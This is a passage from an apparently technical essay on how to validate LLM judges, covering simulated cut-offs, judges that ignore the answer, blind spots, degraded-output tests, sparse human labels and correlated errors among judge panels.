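Chance also affects whether a judge passes. The published figures appear to be averages over many simulated comparisons, but a developer usually has one pair of models and one set of items. With 100 items, a tau near 0.70 has a standard error of roughly 0.035. At distance 1, judge 3 would fail about four times in ten, and judge 4, with an average tau of 0.67, would pass about one time in five.

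A larger problem is that the simulation only ranks the ten judges and gives no reason to accept the first three and reject the rest. Judge 3 makes large errors on 24 of the 100 items. That error rate may be acceptable for finding which COBOL commands a translation tool handles worst, but not for approving translations that will run in a bank.

A developer could supply the missing reason by deciding how much error is tolerable, as Beckler and colleagues did for their evaluators. If the developer tolerates an average error of at most two points in the scores, judge 4 is the weakest acceptable judge and the cut-off at distance 1 is 0.67. If the limit is three points, judge 7 is the weakest acceptable judge and the cut-off is 0.57.

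### A judge that ignores the answer

Suppose a judge reads only the original COBOL program and never looks at the Java translation. It gives high scores to simple programs and low scores to complicated ones. Two models translate five programs:

| Program | True score, weaker model | True score, better model | Judge's score for either translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 28 | 27 |
| B | 13 | 25 | 24 |
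| C | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| D | 14 | 12 | 15 |
| E | 6 | 14 | 10 |

The judge gives both models the same list of scores, so all ten pairs of programs are in the same order and tau is 1. The models tie on every program, and the ordering test counts ties in favour of the better model, so the judge gets 100%.

A perfect judge, which gives every translation its true score, does worse on both measurements. The two models' true scores put seven of the ten pairs of programs in the same order and three in opposite orders, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.40. The perfect judge also correctly prefers the weaker model's translation of program D, so it gets 80% on the ordering test. With a cut-off of 0.70 on tau, the developer would reject the perfect judge and accept the one that ignores the translations.

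Of the three, only the t-test, which Amram and colleagues discarded, gives the correct result. With the perfect judge, the better model's average is 5.2 points higher (p = 0.045, one-sided). With the other judge, the two models' averages are identical and would stay identical no matter how much better one model became.

A judge this consistent is unrealistic, since a language model's scores often vary between runs. If the judge added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its impression of the program, there would be no exact ties and it would get only 50% on the ordering test. But its tau would still be about 0.86 in LaaJMeter's simulation, higher than judge 1's.

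Ties would also return if the judge gave scores on a coarse scale. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and found tied scores in 67% of comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A judge with that many ties that guessed at random the rest of the time would get 67% + 16.5% = 83.5% on the ordering test, about the same as judge 1 at distance 4. Counting each tie as half a success solves this by lowering such a judge's score to 50%.

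The simulation didn't reveal the weakness in tau because all ten of its judges start from the true score and differ only in how much error they add. Among judges like these, a high tau does indicate low noise, but it gives no information about judges that fail in ways nobody simulated.

Real systems can come close to the judge in the example. Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020), in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, trained language models to predict how much editing a machine translation would need. They also trained versions that were given only the original sentence. On eight test sets, these versions kept 62% to 95% of the full models' correlation with the true amount of editing, because difficult sentences tend to get worse translations. Versions that were given only the translation kept 77% to 100%. These were small models trained on particular datasets, so the percentages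 don't carry over to today's LLM judges.

Landesberg's judge shows a milder form of the same problem. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all prompts but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg used the judge to choose the best of four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. With two answers to choose from, the corresponding figure rose from 21% to 61% when a judge was asked to compare them directly.

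So comparing a judge with human labels wouldn't necessarily reveal that it ignores the answer. Such a judge could show a respectable correlation with the tax company's accountant simply because harder questions get worse answers. Landesberg recommends measuring agreement among answers to the same prompt. Without human labels, a developer can require both a high tau and a significant t-test on two models that clearly differ. A judge with large random errors would probably fail the tau requirement, and one that ignores the answers would fail the t-test.

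### Errors that the simulation leaves out

LLM judges also make several less extreme kinds of error that LaaJMeter doesn't simulate. The most relevant to code translation is the blind spot, a type of fault that a judge regularly overlooks. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Blind Spots*, tested four of IBM's production judges on 100 COBOL programs containing deliberate faults. On their own, the judges found about 45% to 63% of the known problems. The true share may be lower, because the known problems were only those that the judge or a rule-based checker had found. The judges were especially prone to overlook missing code, such as a check that a file operation had succeeded.

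Suppose a new version of a model adds that check wherever the old version left it out. A judge with this blind spot gives both versions the same score, so it misses the improvement. LaaJMeter's judges give the better output a higher score on average, even on their troublesome items, although noise can hide the improvement on any one of them. A blind spot also makes scores too high, whereas LaaJMeter's bias is as likely to make them too low as too high.

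A judge may also favour one model's outputs, perhaps because it gives higher scores to that model's style of code comments. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats the system under test as the thing to measure, and breaks a judge's score down into the effects of the system, the item and the judge, plus their interactions. One of these interactions is a judge's preference for one system. Only adding other judges reduces this error, because the preference applies to every item, however many are tested.

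LaaJMeter has no such term, which partly explains why even judge 10 passes the t-test so easily. If two models were really one point apart and a judge gave the weaker one two extra points, the weaker model would score one point higher, whether on 100 items or 10,000. Tau would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the level of the scores.

General harshness or leniency also leaves tau unchanged, and it can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), LLM judges scored 977 essays from the Brazilian exam ENEM on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges ranged from 30 points more lenient than the human scores to 189 points harsher. They also seemed to avoid the ends of the scale, giving the weakest fifth of essays 62 points more than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points less. The 62 and 216 are upper bounds because errors in the human scores exaggerate the pattern. A judge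 that is equally harsh on two models does little harm if a developer only wants to know which is better, but it will reject good translations if the developer requires a score of at least 25 out of 30.

### Choosing realistic noise

Amram and colleagues based their error distributions on experience with real judges but report no measurements to support the error sizes they chose. One way to check noise levels is to have a judge score the same answers many times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) did this 50 times for answers to 29 questions. Random variation made up about 23% of the variance in GPT-4.1-mini's scores and about 42% in GPT-4o-mini's.

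In LaaJMeter, assuming the same spread of true scores as before, noise makes up about 7% of the variance for judge 1, 24% for judge 6 and 33% for judge 10. GPT-4.1-mini would therefore be close to judge 6, and GPT-4o-mini would be noisier than any of the ten. The comparison is rough, because the noise share also depends on how much the answers differ in quality, and both models are small and old. Still, it suggests that LaaJMeter's worst judge isn't unrealistically noisy.

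*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, however, that rerunning a judge with a fixed prompt doesn't measure the error due to the prompt's wording. A developer who settles on one wording will get that error every time. In a pilot for the paper, a judge gave each of 20 responses the same score on two occasions. This shows that the judge was consistent with that prompt, but not how it would have scored the responses with a paraphrased one. To measure the effect of wording, a developer would have to score the same responses with paraphrased instructions.

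The choice of scale also affects a judge's scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 numerical scales and converted all the results to a range of 0 to 100. After conversion, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than ten points from those given on a scale from 0 to 5. The effect was larger for tasks that call for judgement, such as grading writing, than for tasks with a checkable answer. An estimate of noise from the seven-point scale of Froimovich and colleagues may therefore be wrong for a simulation with scores from 0 to 30.

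### True scores from another judge

LaaJMeter is supposed to help developers who don't know how good their judge is, but its true scores come from the output of an LLM judge. If that judge avoids extreme scores, the simulated models will have too few very good and very bad translations. If the judge is noisy, the simulated models' scores may be too spread out.

The circularity is limited because the simulation uses only the overall distribution of scores, which only has to look typical, as with Beckler and colleagues' reference data. But the spread of the scores directly affects the cut-off, because the same amount of noise changes the ranking more when the true scores are close together. If their standard deviation were 4 instead of 6.2, even judge 1 would have a tau of only about 0.69 at distance 1, and none of the ten judges would reach 0.70 on average.

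Amram and colleagues also describe an extension for future work. A developer with some human labels could simulate the expert too, either by treating the true scores as the expert's or by adding noise to them. The developer could then set cut-offs for measurements that compare a judge with a person, such as mean squared error (the average squared difference between their scores).

The extension would run into the same difficulty as the simulated human observers, because the developer has to assume how accurate the expert is. If the judge and the expert make independent errors, and the expert has no overall bias, the mean squared error between them is the judge's own mean squared error plus the variance of the expert's noise. A result of about 12 could then come from any of these pairs:

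| Judge | Judge's own squared error | Standard deviation of expert's noise | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 3.2 | 3 | 12.2 |
| Judge 3 | 7.7 | 2 | 11.7 |
| Judge 5 | 12.2 | 0 | 12.2 |

LaaJMeter also lacks an outside check. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych validate evaluation metrics on artificial data, made by having language models degrade real texts in controlled ways. They compare the resulting ranking of metrics with the ranking from human benchmarks, and report that the artificial data are a reliable substitute in translation, question answering and summarisation. A similar test of LaaJMeter would take a task with plenty of human labels, set a cut-off as if there were none, and see whether the judges above it agree better with people. The LaaJMeter group's *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025)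 takes a more direct approach, using real outputs of known quality.

### Varying the error model

A developer can test how much a simulated cut-off depends on its assumptions by changing them one at a time. The developer needs to choose the weakest acceptable judge first and keep it the same throughout, so that its score under each set of assumptions is the cut-off those assumptions imply.

Suppose judge 3 is the weakest acceptable judge and judge 10 is clearly unacceptable. The table gives their expected tau under different assumptions, again calculated with normally distributed true scores. The errors are equally large in every row. In the last two rows, some of the noise on troublesome items repeats, meaning the judge makes the same error on an item for both models. This could happen if a judge misreads the COBOL program and therefore misjudges every translation the same way.

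| Assumption | Judge 3 | Judge 10 |
|---|---|---|
| As in LaaJMeter, distance 1 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Distance 10 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| True scores closer together (standard deviation 4) | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| True scores further apart (standard deviation 9) | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Half of the noise variance on troublesome items repeats | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| All of it repeats | 0.86 | 0.91 |

In the first five rows, the cut-off for judge 3 ranges from 0.59 to 0.78. A cut-off of 0.70 would reject judge 3 on average if the models were far apart or the true scores close together. A cut-off of 0.59 would never reject it, but would accept judge 10 in two of the rows. If the developer can estimate how far apart the models are and how much the outputs vary in quality, the range narrows and a single cut-off is easier to defend.

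In the last row, judge 10 scores higher than judge 3, so no cut-off on tau can separate them correctly. Whether this matters depends on what the judge is for. This judge 10 would be good at choosing between model versions, because repeated errors cancel out when a developer compares two models on the same items. It would be a poor choice for deciding which translations to approve, because its scores on individual translations would still be off by an average of 3.6 points.

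The developer should also include judges with other kinds of error, such as blind spots and favouritism. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a model from educational testing that can represent several others. The judge forms an impression of an output, which is its true quality θ plus noise, and gives a score of k or higher if the impression exceeds a threshold β_k. The probability of this is

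P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

where a larger α means less noise. Lowering all the thresholds produces a lenient judge, and moving the highest and lowest ones outwards produces a judge that rarely gives extreme scores. The model also creates ties, because all scores are whole steps on the scale. The paper fits separate values of α and β_k for each version of a prompt, including one with a typo and a paraphrase, so a developer could use it to simulate sensitivity to wording as well.

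If an unacceptable judge passes under some plausible error model, the developer can raise the cut-off or add a second measurement. Raising the cut-off won't reject the judge that ignores the answer, because its tau is already 1, but adding the t-test will. If a judge favours one model, the t-test helps only when the favoured model is the weaker one. Otherwise the favouritism makes the test easier to pass, so the developer would need to repeat it with several pairs of models from different families.

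## Evidence from outputs of known quality and sparse labels

LaaJMeter's cut-offs depend on the errors its developers chose to simulate. To find out whether a real judge makes similar errors, a developer needs real outputs and some independent knowledge of how good they are. Even without a true score for every output, knowing that one output is better than another, or having one person's opinion of each, can help.

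### Outputs made worse in steps

*Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* introduces REFINE, which tests judges on outputs whose order of quality the developer already knows:

1. For each input, produce three outputs of decreasing quality.
2. Have LLM evaluators score each output from 0 to 100, once for how well it matches the input and once in the reverse direction. Average the two scores, and drop any trio whose averages are in the wrong order.
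3. Have each candidate judge score the remaining outputs, in this case from 1 to 7.
4. Calculate the judge's alignment score, which is the share of pairs in which it gives the better output a strictly higher score.

Ties count as failures, so the judge that ignored the Java translation would get 0 here instead of the 100% it got on LaaJMeter's ordering test. A judge that picked scores from 1 to 7 at random would get 3/7, or 0.43.

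The IBM group tested 12 judge configurations, made up of six models with two prompts each, on three COBOL tasks:

| Task | How the outputs get worse | Trios kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising COBOL | Copy the start of a good summary, then have a small model continue with unlikely words | 147 of 285 | Four configurations eliminated, the other eight close together |
| Translating COBOL to Java | Use models with 70, 3 and 1 billion parameters | 174 of 241 | Large differences, with some configurations close together |
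| Writing COBOL from instructions | Insert errors into real code, then change half of the names | 234 of 300 | One model failed, the others all scored high |

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, failed on all three tasks. DeepSeek Coder, which specialises in programming, did unexpectedly badly on the first two, so a model's general strengths are a poor predictor of how well it judges.

The group then ran a second round on the summaries, with smaller differences in quality. The three best judges all scored lower and were still close together. Rewriting their prompts based on their mistakes improved two of the three. Over several such rounds, IBM found configurations that raised the alignment score from below 0.7 to above 0.9 on some tasks.

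REFINE ranks judges but doesn't establish what alignment score is enough, which depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. In the second round, the best summaries scored on average 7.3 points above the middle ones on the 0-to-100 scale, and the middle ones 13.0 points above the worst. One step on a seven-point scale covers about 16.7 points, so a perfectly accurate judge that rounded to the nearest step would tie the best and middle summaries more than half the time. If every trio had the average differences, the judge's alignment score would be about 0.90 in the first round and 0.74 in the second. With a cut-off of 0.80, it would pass in the first round and fail in the second.

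The results can also help correct a simulation. Suppose one output is truly three points better than another on LaaJMeter's scale of 0 to 30, and a real judge orders 90% of such pairs correctly. If its errors are independent and normally distributed, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3 / (1.28 × √2), or about 1.7. The developer can compare this with the noise in LaaJMeter's simulated judges, which has a standard deviation of 1 on items they handle well and 5 on the others, to check whether that mixture is realistic.

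Step 2 makes the test easier for some judges than for others. Llama 3 405B and Mistral Medium filtered the summary trios, and both were also candidate judges with different prompts. If Llama 3 405B misordered a trio, the filter was likely to remove it before the same model had to judge it. Both models finished among the top three. The filter also removed about half of the summary trios, and those that remained were probably the clearer cases. A developer could avoid favoring some candidates by filtering with models that are not candidates, and could ask an expert to check the order of a few dozen discarded trios.

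### Changes that matter and changes that don't

A judge can do well on REFINE by noticing any sign of poor quality, including signs unrelated to what it is supposed to grade. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with small edits, some of which should change the verdict and some of which should not.

Their judges decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. In the claim "The drug may reduce pain in adults", replacing "adults" with "patients of all ages" makes the claim broader, and deleting "may" makes it stronger. A judge should detect either change, but reordering or reformatting the sentence should not affect its verdict.

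Three people compared all 478 sentence pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if at least two of the three agreed that it had the intended effect, and dropped two types of edit on which people disagreed too often. They also used separate model families to write, check and judge the edits, which avoids the overlap in REFINE.

The seven judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose each judge's pass mark so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the neutral edits.

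| Edit | Average share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Neutral: format, style or word order | 6% |
| Broader claim | 38% |
| Stronger claim | 26% |

Overall, the judges changed their verdict on only 32% of the edits that should have changed it. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 56%. Llama 4 Scout tied with one other judge as the most stable, at 98% on neutral edits, but it changed its verdict on only 9% of the edits that mattered.

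Both figures are necessary because a developer can't infer one from the other. Chen and colleagues prove that neither limits the other. A judge that always gives the same verdict is perfectly stable but detects no changes, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit detects every change but is useless.

The 32% may understate what the judges noticed, because a judge can notice a change without moving its score across the pass mark. The study covers four domains but tests only one kind of judgement. Still, it measures something LaaJMeter leaves out. A developer could run the same kind of test on their own task, then simulate a judge that misses each type of fault as often as the real one does.

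### Do artificial defects resemble natural ones?

Artificial defects don't always have the intended effect. When Chen and colleagues had a model turn observations into general statements, only 26 of 45 edits broadened the claim, according to most of the human readers. They also had the model add padding that was meant to be neutral, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In a first batch of 46, 67% of the claims had changed, according to most readers. Three rewrites of the model's instructions didn't solve this, but an automatic check for such phrases reduced the figure to 11%.

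Artificial defects can also be too easy to spot. In REFINE's third task, the inserted errors include misspelled commands such as PERFROM, which a spelling checker could find without understanding the program. Nearly every judge did well on that task. The judges differed much more on the translations, where the errors were real mistakes made by weaker models. Typos being easier to detect than real mistakes could explain this, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and the paper doesn't test the same judges on both kinds of error within one task.

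Natural errors can also be a poor test of a judge if they come from a weaker model than the one being evaluated. A model with one billion parameters often writes Java that doesn't compile, while the strong model a company wants to test may write Java that compiles and fails only when an account balance is negative. A judge that can tell a 70-billion-parameter model from a 1-billion-parameter one may be unable to tell two strong models apart.

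One safeguard is to test how well a simple program ranks the same outputs. Chen and colleagues trained programs that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, to predict which of two answers a benchmark labels as better. On four public benchmarks these programs were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a dataset whose labels recorded how each answer had been produced, they were right 99.6% of the time. If a similar program can rank REFINE's outputs almost as well as the judge does, a high alignment score is weak evidence that the judge is competent in COBOL.

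A better source of natural defects is the system's own history. The tax company may have answers that its accountant corrected after a customer complained. The corrected version is better than the original, and the chatbot really made the mistake. However, these pairs include only mistakes that somebody noticed.

### One human label per item

Ordered outputs show whether a judge can tell better from worse, but not whether its scores reflect an expert's priorities. Even a few human labels can help with that. In a study by Fandina and colleagues, six models each explained the same 25 COBOL programs, and seven experts rated the explanations from 1 to 7. Only one expert rated each program's six explanations. One expert handled ten programs, while another handled only one.

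The SparseAlign method uses these scores to rank the six models and then checks whether the judge ranks them the same way. Apart from four missing scores for one model, each expert scored every model on the same programs, so a harsh expert lowers all six averages about equally.

The ranking starts with each model's average score. Two models count as tied if their averages differ by less than about 0.23 points, which is one sixth of the typical standard deviation of a model's scores. To break a tie, each expert votes for the model they scored higher on average, with a weight equal to their share of the programs. Models 1 and 6 had the same average, 5.08, and model 6 won the vote by 0.56 to 0.44. The difference between the two shares, 0.12, is the confidence in that result. Pairs that are not tied get a confidence of 1.

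The judge's error has two parts. The rank disagreement adds up the confidence of every pair of models that the judge puts in the wrong order or ties, and divides the total by the number of pairs, which is 15. The score error is the average difference between the experts' and the judge's average scores for each model, after converting both to a range of 0 to 1. The alignment score is one minus a weighted average of the two, and the published results fit equal weights. (REFINE's alignment score is a different measure with the same name.)

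Fandina and colleagues tested two real judges and two simulated ones. One simulated judge gives random scores. The other copies the human scores but shifts 10% of each model's scores up or down by one point.

| Judge | Rank disagreement | Score error | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.475 | 0.347 | 0.589 |
| Llama 3 405B | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
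| Altered copy of the human scores | 0.211 | 0.058 | 0.866 |

### What the two reference points add

The useful part of the scale starts near 0.59, the simulated random judge's score, so 0.74 is less than three quarters of the way to perfection. The two real judges are 55% and 62% of the way from the random judge to the altered copy.

However, a single random judge is a weak reference point when there are only six models to rank. A random judge whose score error stayed at 0.347 would reach 0.74 by luck about 6% of the time. A developer should therefore simulate many random judges and check how often they match or beat the real one. Adding simulated judges of intermediate quality, as LaaJMeter does, would also help, because the score of the weakest acceptable one could serve as the cut-off.

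The altered copy represents a good but imperfect judge. It isn't a human baseline, though, because it contains no second opinion. Its scores match the experts' on 90% of explanations and are never more than one point away on the rest. Two people scoring independently on a seven-point scale would usually differ more than that. The copy also repeats the experts' mistakes almost perfectly, which another competent person wouldn't do. Its score of 0.866 depends on the developers' choice to alter 10% of the scores, and altering 30% would probably lower it. So the gap between 0.76 and 0.866 doesn't show that Llama 4 Maverick is worse than a human expert.

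The copy's result does show how fragile the human ranking is. Changing a tenth of the scores by one point produced a rank disagreement of 0.211, equivalent to losing about three of the 15 pairs. This is partly because SparseAlign sets its limit for ties at one sixth of the standard deviation, while the standard error of one model's average over 25 programs is a fifth. For example, models 2 and 5 differ by 0.28 points and get a confidence of 1, but the published scores give that difference a standard error of 0.31. The best and worst models differ by 0.88 points, about three standard errors, so the data do separate those two.

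The same scores allow a rough comparison between experts, even though no explanation has two human labels. The six models can be ranked by their average scores from the expert with ten programs, and again by their average scores from the other six experts, who had the remaining 15. The two rankings agree on eight pairs of models and disagree on five. In the other two pairs, the models tie in the six experts' ranking. Some of the disagreement comes from the programs rather than the experts, because a model may explain some programs well and others badly.

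A developer could make the comparison fair by having the judge rank the models on the first expert's ten programs, then comparing that ranking with the other six experts' ranking on their 15. If the judge's ranking matched theirs about as well as the first expert's did, the judge would have passed a rough version of the test against a held-out annotator. The result would be imprecise with so few programs, but unlike the altered copy, it would reflect real disagreement between people.

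### A judge that agrees with itself

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared how consistently judges scored over repeated runs, which a developer can measure without labels, to how closely they agreed with human ratings. Nine people scored 300 answers from a small language model, and two judges scored each answer three times.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
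| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the human score, out of 100 | 27.7 | 18.6 |

The more consistent judge was less accurate. Noisy human ratings can't explain the low correlations, because the nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. Both judges are small and old by current standards, so better models may well agree more closely with people. But Norman and colleagues found the same combination of high repeat agreement and strong position bias in a much larger set of judges.

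Consistency is more useful for rejecting judges than for accepting them. Suppose a judge gives the same pass-or-fail verdict in two independent runs on a share c of the answers. Its accuracy in a single run can be at most

(1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2

The same formula gave the accuracy of two equally good accountants, but here it gives only an upper limit on the judge's accuracy. A judge that repeats its verdict on 82% of answers can be right on at most 90% of them. If the tax company needs 90% accuracy, it can therefore reject, without any human labels, any judge whose true repeat rate is below 82%. But a judge that repeats its verdict on 99% of answers could have any accuracy from almost 0 to 99.5%.

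Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, are more optimistic about tests without human labels, partly because human labels are biased too. Their test suite, Sage, draws on axioms of rational choice. A well-known example is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A judge that often breaks such rules must be making some errors. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer never breaks this one, so these tests, like repeated runs, can miss a consistent bias.

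### Judges that agree with one another

Different models may share mistakes rather than catch each other's, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, a 2026 Amazon Science article, gives the example of ten judges that vote eight to two that a passage is relevant to a question. The eight may all be making the same mistake if they have similar training or use the same prompt.

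Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this happens. They had five open models judge pairs of answers with two prompts each, which makes ten judges, and calculated how strongly the judges' errors correlated. The average correlation was 0.21. They then calculated an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges and a correlation of 0.206, the result is 3.5, so their average error rate is about as uncertain as that of three or four independent judges.

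Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models didn't help much, because errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) similarly reports that nine frontier models from seven families provided about two independent votes.

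The following example shows why this matters for a cut-off. Suppose two judges are each right on 92% of the tax answers.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84.6% | 88.8% |
| Both wrong | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Agreement | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy estimated from agreement | 92% | 97% |

As with accountants who share mistakes, a company that assumed independence would overestimate the judges' accuracy, here by five percentage points.

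Many judges share the error of being too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found a strong positive bias in LLM judges. They recognised more than 96% of correct outputs but fewer than 25% of incorrect ones, according to a summary from the researchers' institute (AICET, *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*). If 5% of the tax answers were bad, two judges with rates of 96% and 25% would agree on 91% of answers even if they made their errors independently, yet each would still pass three quarters of the bad answers. In the study, majority voting helped only slightly, so the researchers proposed letting a minority of the judges veto an output.

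#### Correcting for shared errors

Statisticians can try to discount votes that carry the same information. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a way to estimate each item's unknown true label without any human labels. The program guesses the labels from the judges' votes, uses the guesses to estimate how reliable each judge is and which judges tend to vote together, and then uses those estimates to improve the guesses. It repeats these steps.

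They also prove that if a method assumes judges are independent, its error rate can stay above zero however many judges are added. In their example, every judge is right more often than not, but on some items nearly all of them give the wrong answer. The method treats this agreement as overwhelming evidence for that answer.

In Amazon Science's tests with ten judges, the new method was right on 91% of relevance decisions, compared with 82% for a vote weighted by each judge's estimated reliability. The figures were 79% and 69% on toxicity, and 81% and 74% on summaries. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports a less encouraging result. Even with access to the correct answers, established methods of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. The two studies use different tasks and methods, so they don't directly contradict each other.

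In both cases, the researchers needed reference labels to measure how well the combined votes worked. A company without labels could run the same program but wouldn't know whether it had reached 91% or 79%. The votes alone can't always show whether judges agree because they are right or because they share a bias. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate the two by modelling hidden influences on the scores, such as a preference for long answers. *VoirDire* (2026) uses controlled edits, much as Chen and colleagues do, to measure how irrelevant changes shift all the judges' scores, then reduces the effect of those shifts. It uses the most outside information of these methods, because the developer knows what each edit changed.

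Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure accuracy and shared errors. They found that the errors of frontier and open models were only weakly correlated (0.07). Combining six frontier judges with five open ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, while the three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3%. A more independent panel is therefore better for detecting shared mistakes, but not necessarily for making decisions.

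### When rankings survive without true labels

Sometimes a developer only needs to know which of several systems is best. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, worked out when judges can identify the best system without any true labels, given unlimited data.

With two possible scores, such as pass and fail, the ranking is recoverable in either of these situations:

- At least one judge makes errors at the same rates for every system, and is more likely to pass a good answer than a bad one.
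- At least two judges meet these conditions for every system except themselves, and there are at least four systems to rank.

The first case follows from a short calculation. If a judge passes a share t of good answers and a share f of bad ones, and a system's true share of good answers is π, the judge passes

f + (t − f)π

of that system's answers. As long as t is greater than f, a better system gets a higher pass rate. This is true even for a very weak judge, so the result doesn't provide a minimum accuracy for accepting one. It also doesn't reveal how good the systems are. Observed pass rates of 74% and 66% could mean that 80% and 70% of the answers are good, if t is 0.9 and f is 0.1. If t is 0.8 and f is 0.5, the same pass rates mean 80% and 53%.

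The condition that error rates stay the same is easy to violate. Suppose 80% of system A's answers and 75% of system B's are good, and the judge passes 90% of good answers from both. If it passes 10% of A's bad answers but 30% of B's, perhaps because B writes more fluently, A's pass rate is 74% and B's is 75%. The judge ranks the worse system first, and more data won't correct this.

With three or more possible scores, the ranking generally can't be recovered even when error rates are the same for every system. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two systems from 1 to 3:

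| | Number of 1s, 2s and 3s | Average |
|---|---|---|
| System A, judge's scores | 20, 60, 20 | 2.00 |
| System B, judge's scores | 30, 35, 35 | 2.05 |
| System A, if half the answers that deserve a 1 get a 2 | 40, 40, 20 | 1.80 |
| System B, if half the answers that deserve a 1 get a 2 | 60, 5, 35 | 1.75 |

B is better if the judge is always right, but A is better if the judge is too generous to half of the worst answers. Both possibilities fit the judge's scores exactly, so a developer needs outside evidence to choose between them. The developer can still conclude that A has fewer answers that deserve a 1, because that is true in both cases.

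This result applies to the 1 to 7 scales that IBM's judges use. A ranking on such a scale can still hold under any plausible pattern of errors if the differences between systems are very large. Vossler and colleagues recommend stating assumptions about the judge's errors, calculating the ranking, and repeating the calculation with other assumptions.

The method was tested on 19 models with two fairly weak judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with right or wrong answers, its ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the true one, compared with 0.72 for averaging the judges' scores. Its 95% intervals contained the true rank for 85% of the models. On Omni-MATH, where judges could also give partial credit, the intervals contained the true rank for only 56% of the models under the assumption that each judge's errors were the same for all systems. Allowing the errors to differ widely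 raised this to 90% but also widened the range of possible ranks.

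## Strict and lenient cut-offs

Any cut-off, however well supported, will misclassify some judges. A false acceptance means using a judge whose true quality is too low, and a false rejection means discarding one that was good enough. A stricter cut-off leads to fewer false acceptances and more false rejections.

Judges, like cut-offs, can be strict or lenient. A strict judge fails any answer that isn't clearly good, so it passes few bad answers but also fails many good ones. A strict cut-off doesn't necessarily select strict judges, because a judge that passes every answer can reach high agreement when few answers are bad.

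### A strict judge that would fail common cut-offs

Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, used a strict judge. A merge conflict arises when two programmers change the same lines of code and the software that combines their work can't reconcile the versions. To find out how often language models resolve such conflicts acceptably, Shen had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each proposed resolution with the one the developers had chosen. Shen first checked this judge on 292 resolutions from older merge tools, which already had human labels:

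| | Human: acceptable | Human: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 117 | 0 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 64 | 111 |

People agreed with all 117 of the judge's acceptances, so its precision was 100%. But it accepted only 117 of the 181 resolutions that people found acceptable, a recall of 64.6%. Its overall agreement with people was 78.1%, which would fail an 80% cut-off, and its kappa was 0.58, which falls short of "substantial" agreement.

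The judge still suited Shen's purpose of not overstating the language models' performance. A judge whose only mistake is rejecting acceptable resolutions gives a lower bound on the share that are acceptable. Shen's judge accepted 55.1% of GPT-5.4's resolutions and 61.7% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's on conflicts where the two edits were truly incompatible. It would be less useful for deciding which resolutions a programmer should recheck, because 64 of its 175 rejections (37%) were unnecessary.

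The lower bound is less certain than the judge's 100% precision suggests. The judge made no mistakes on 111 unacceptable resolutions, but its true error rate on such resolutions could still be about 3%. Shen also checked the judge on the output of merge tools but used it on the output of language models. Five of the language models' resolutions failed an automatic test for valid code structure, and the judge had accepted four of them. This changes the results by only a few percentage points, but it shows that the judge's precision was below 100% on the new outputs.

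### How often a cut-off gives the wrong answer

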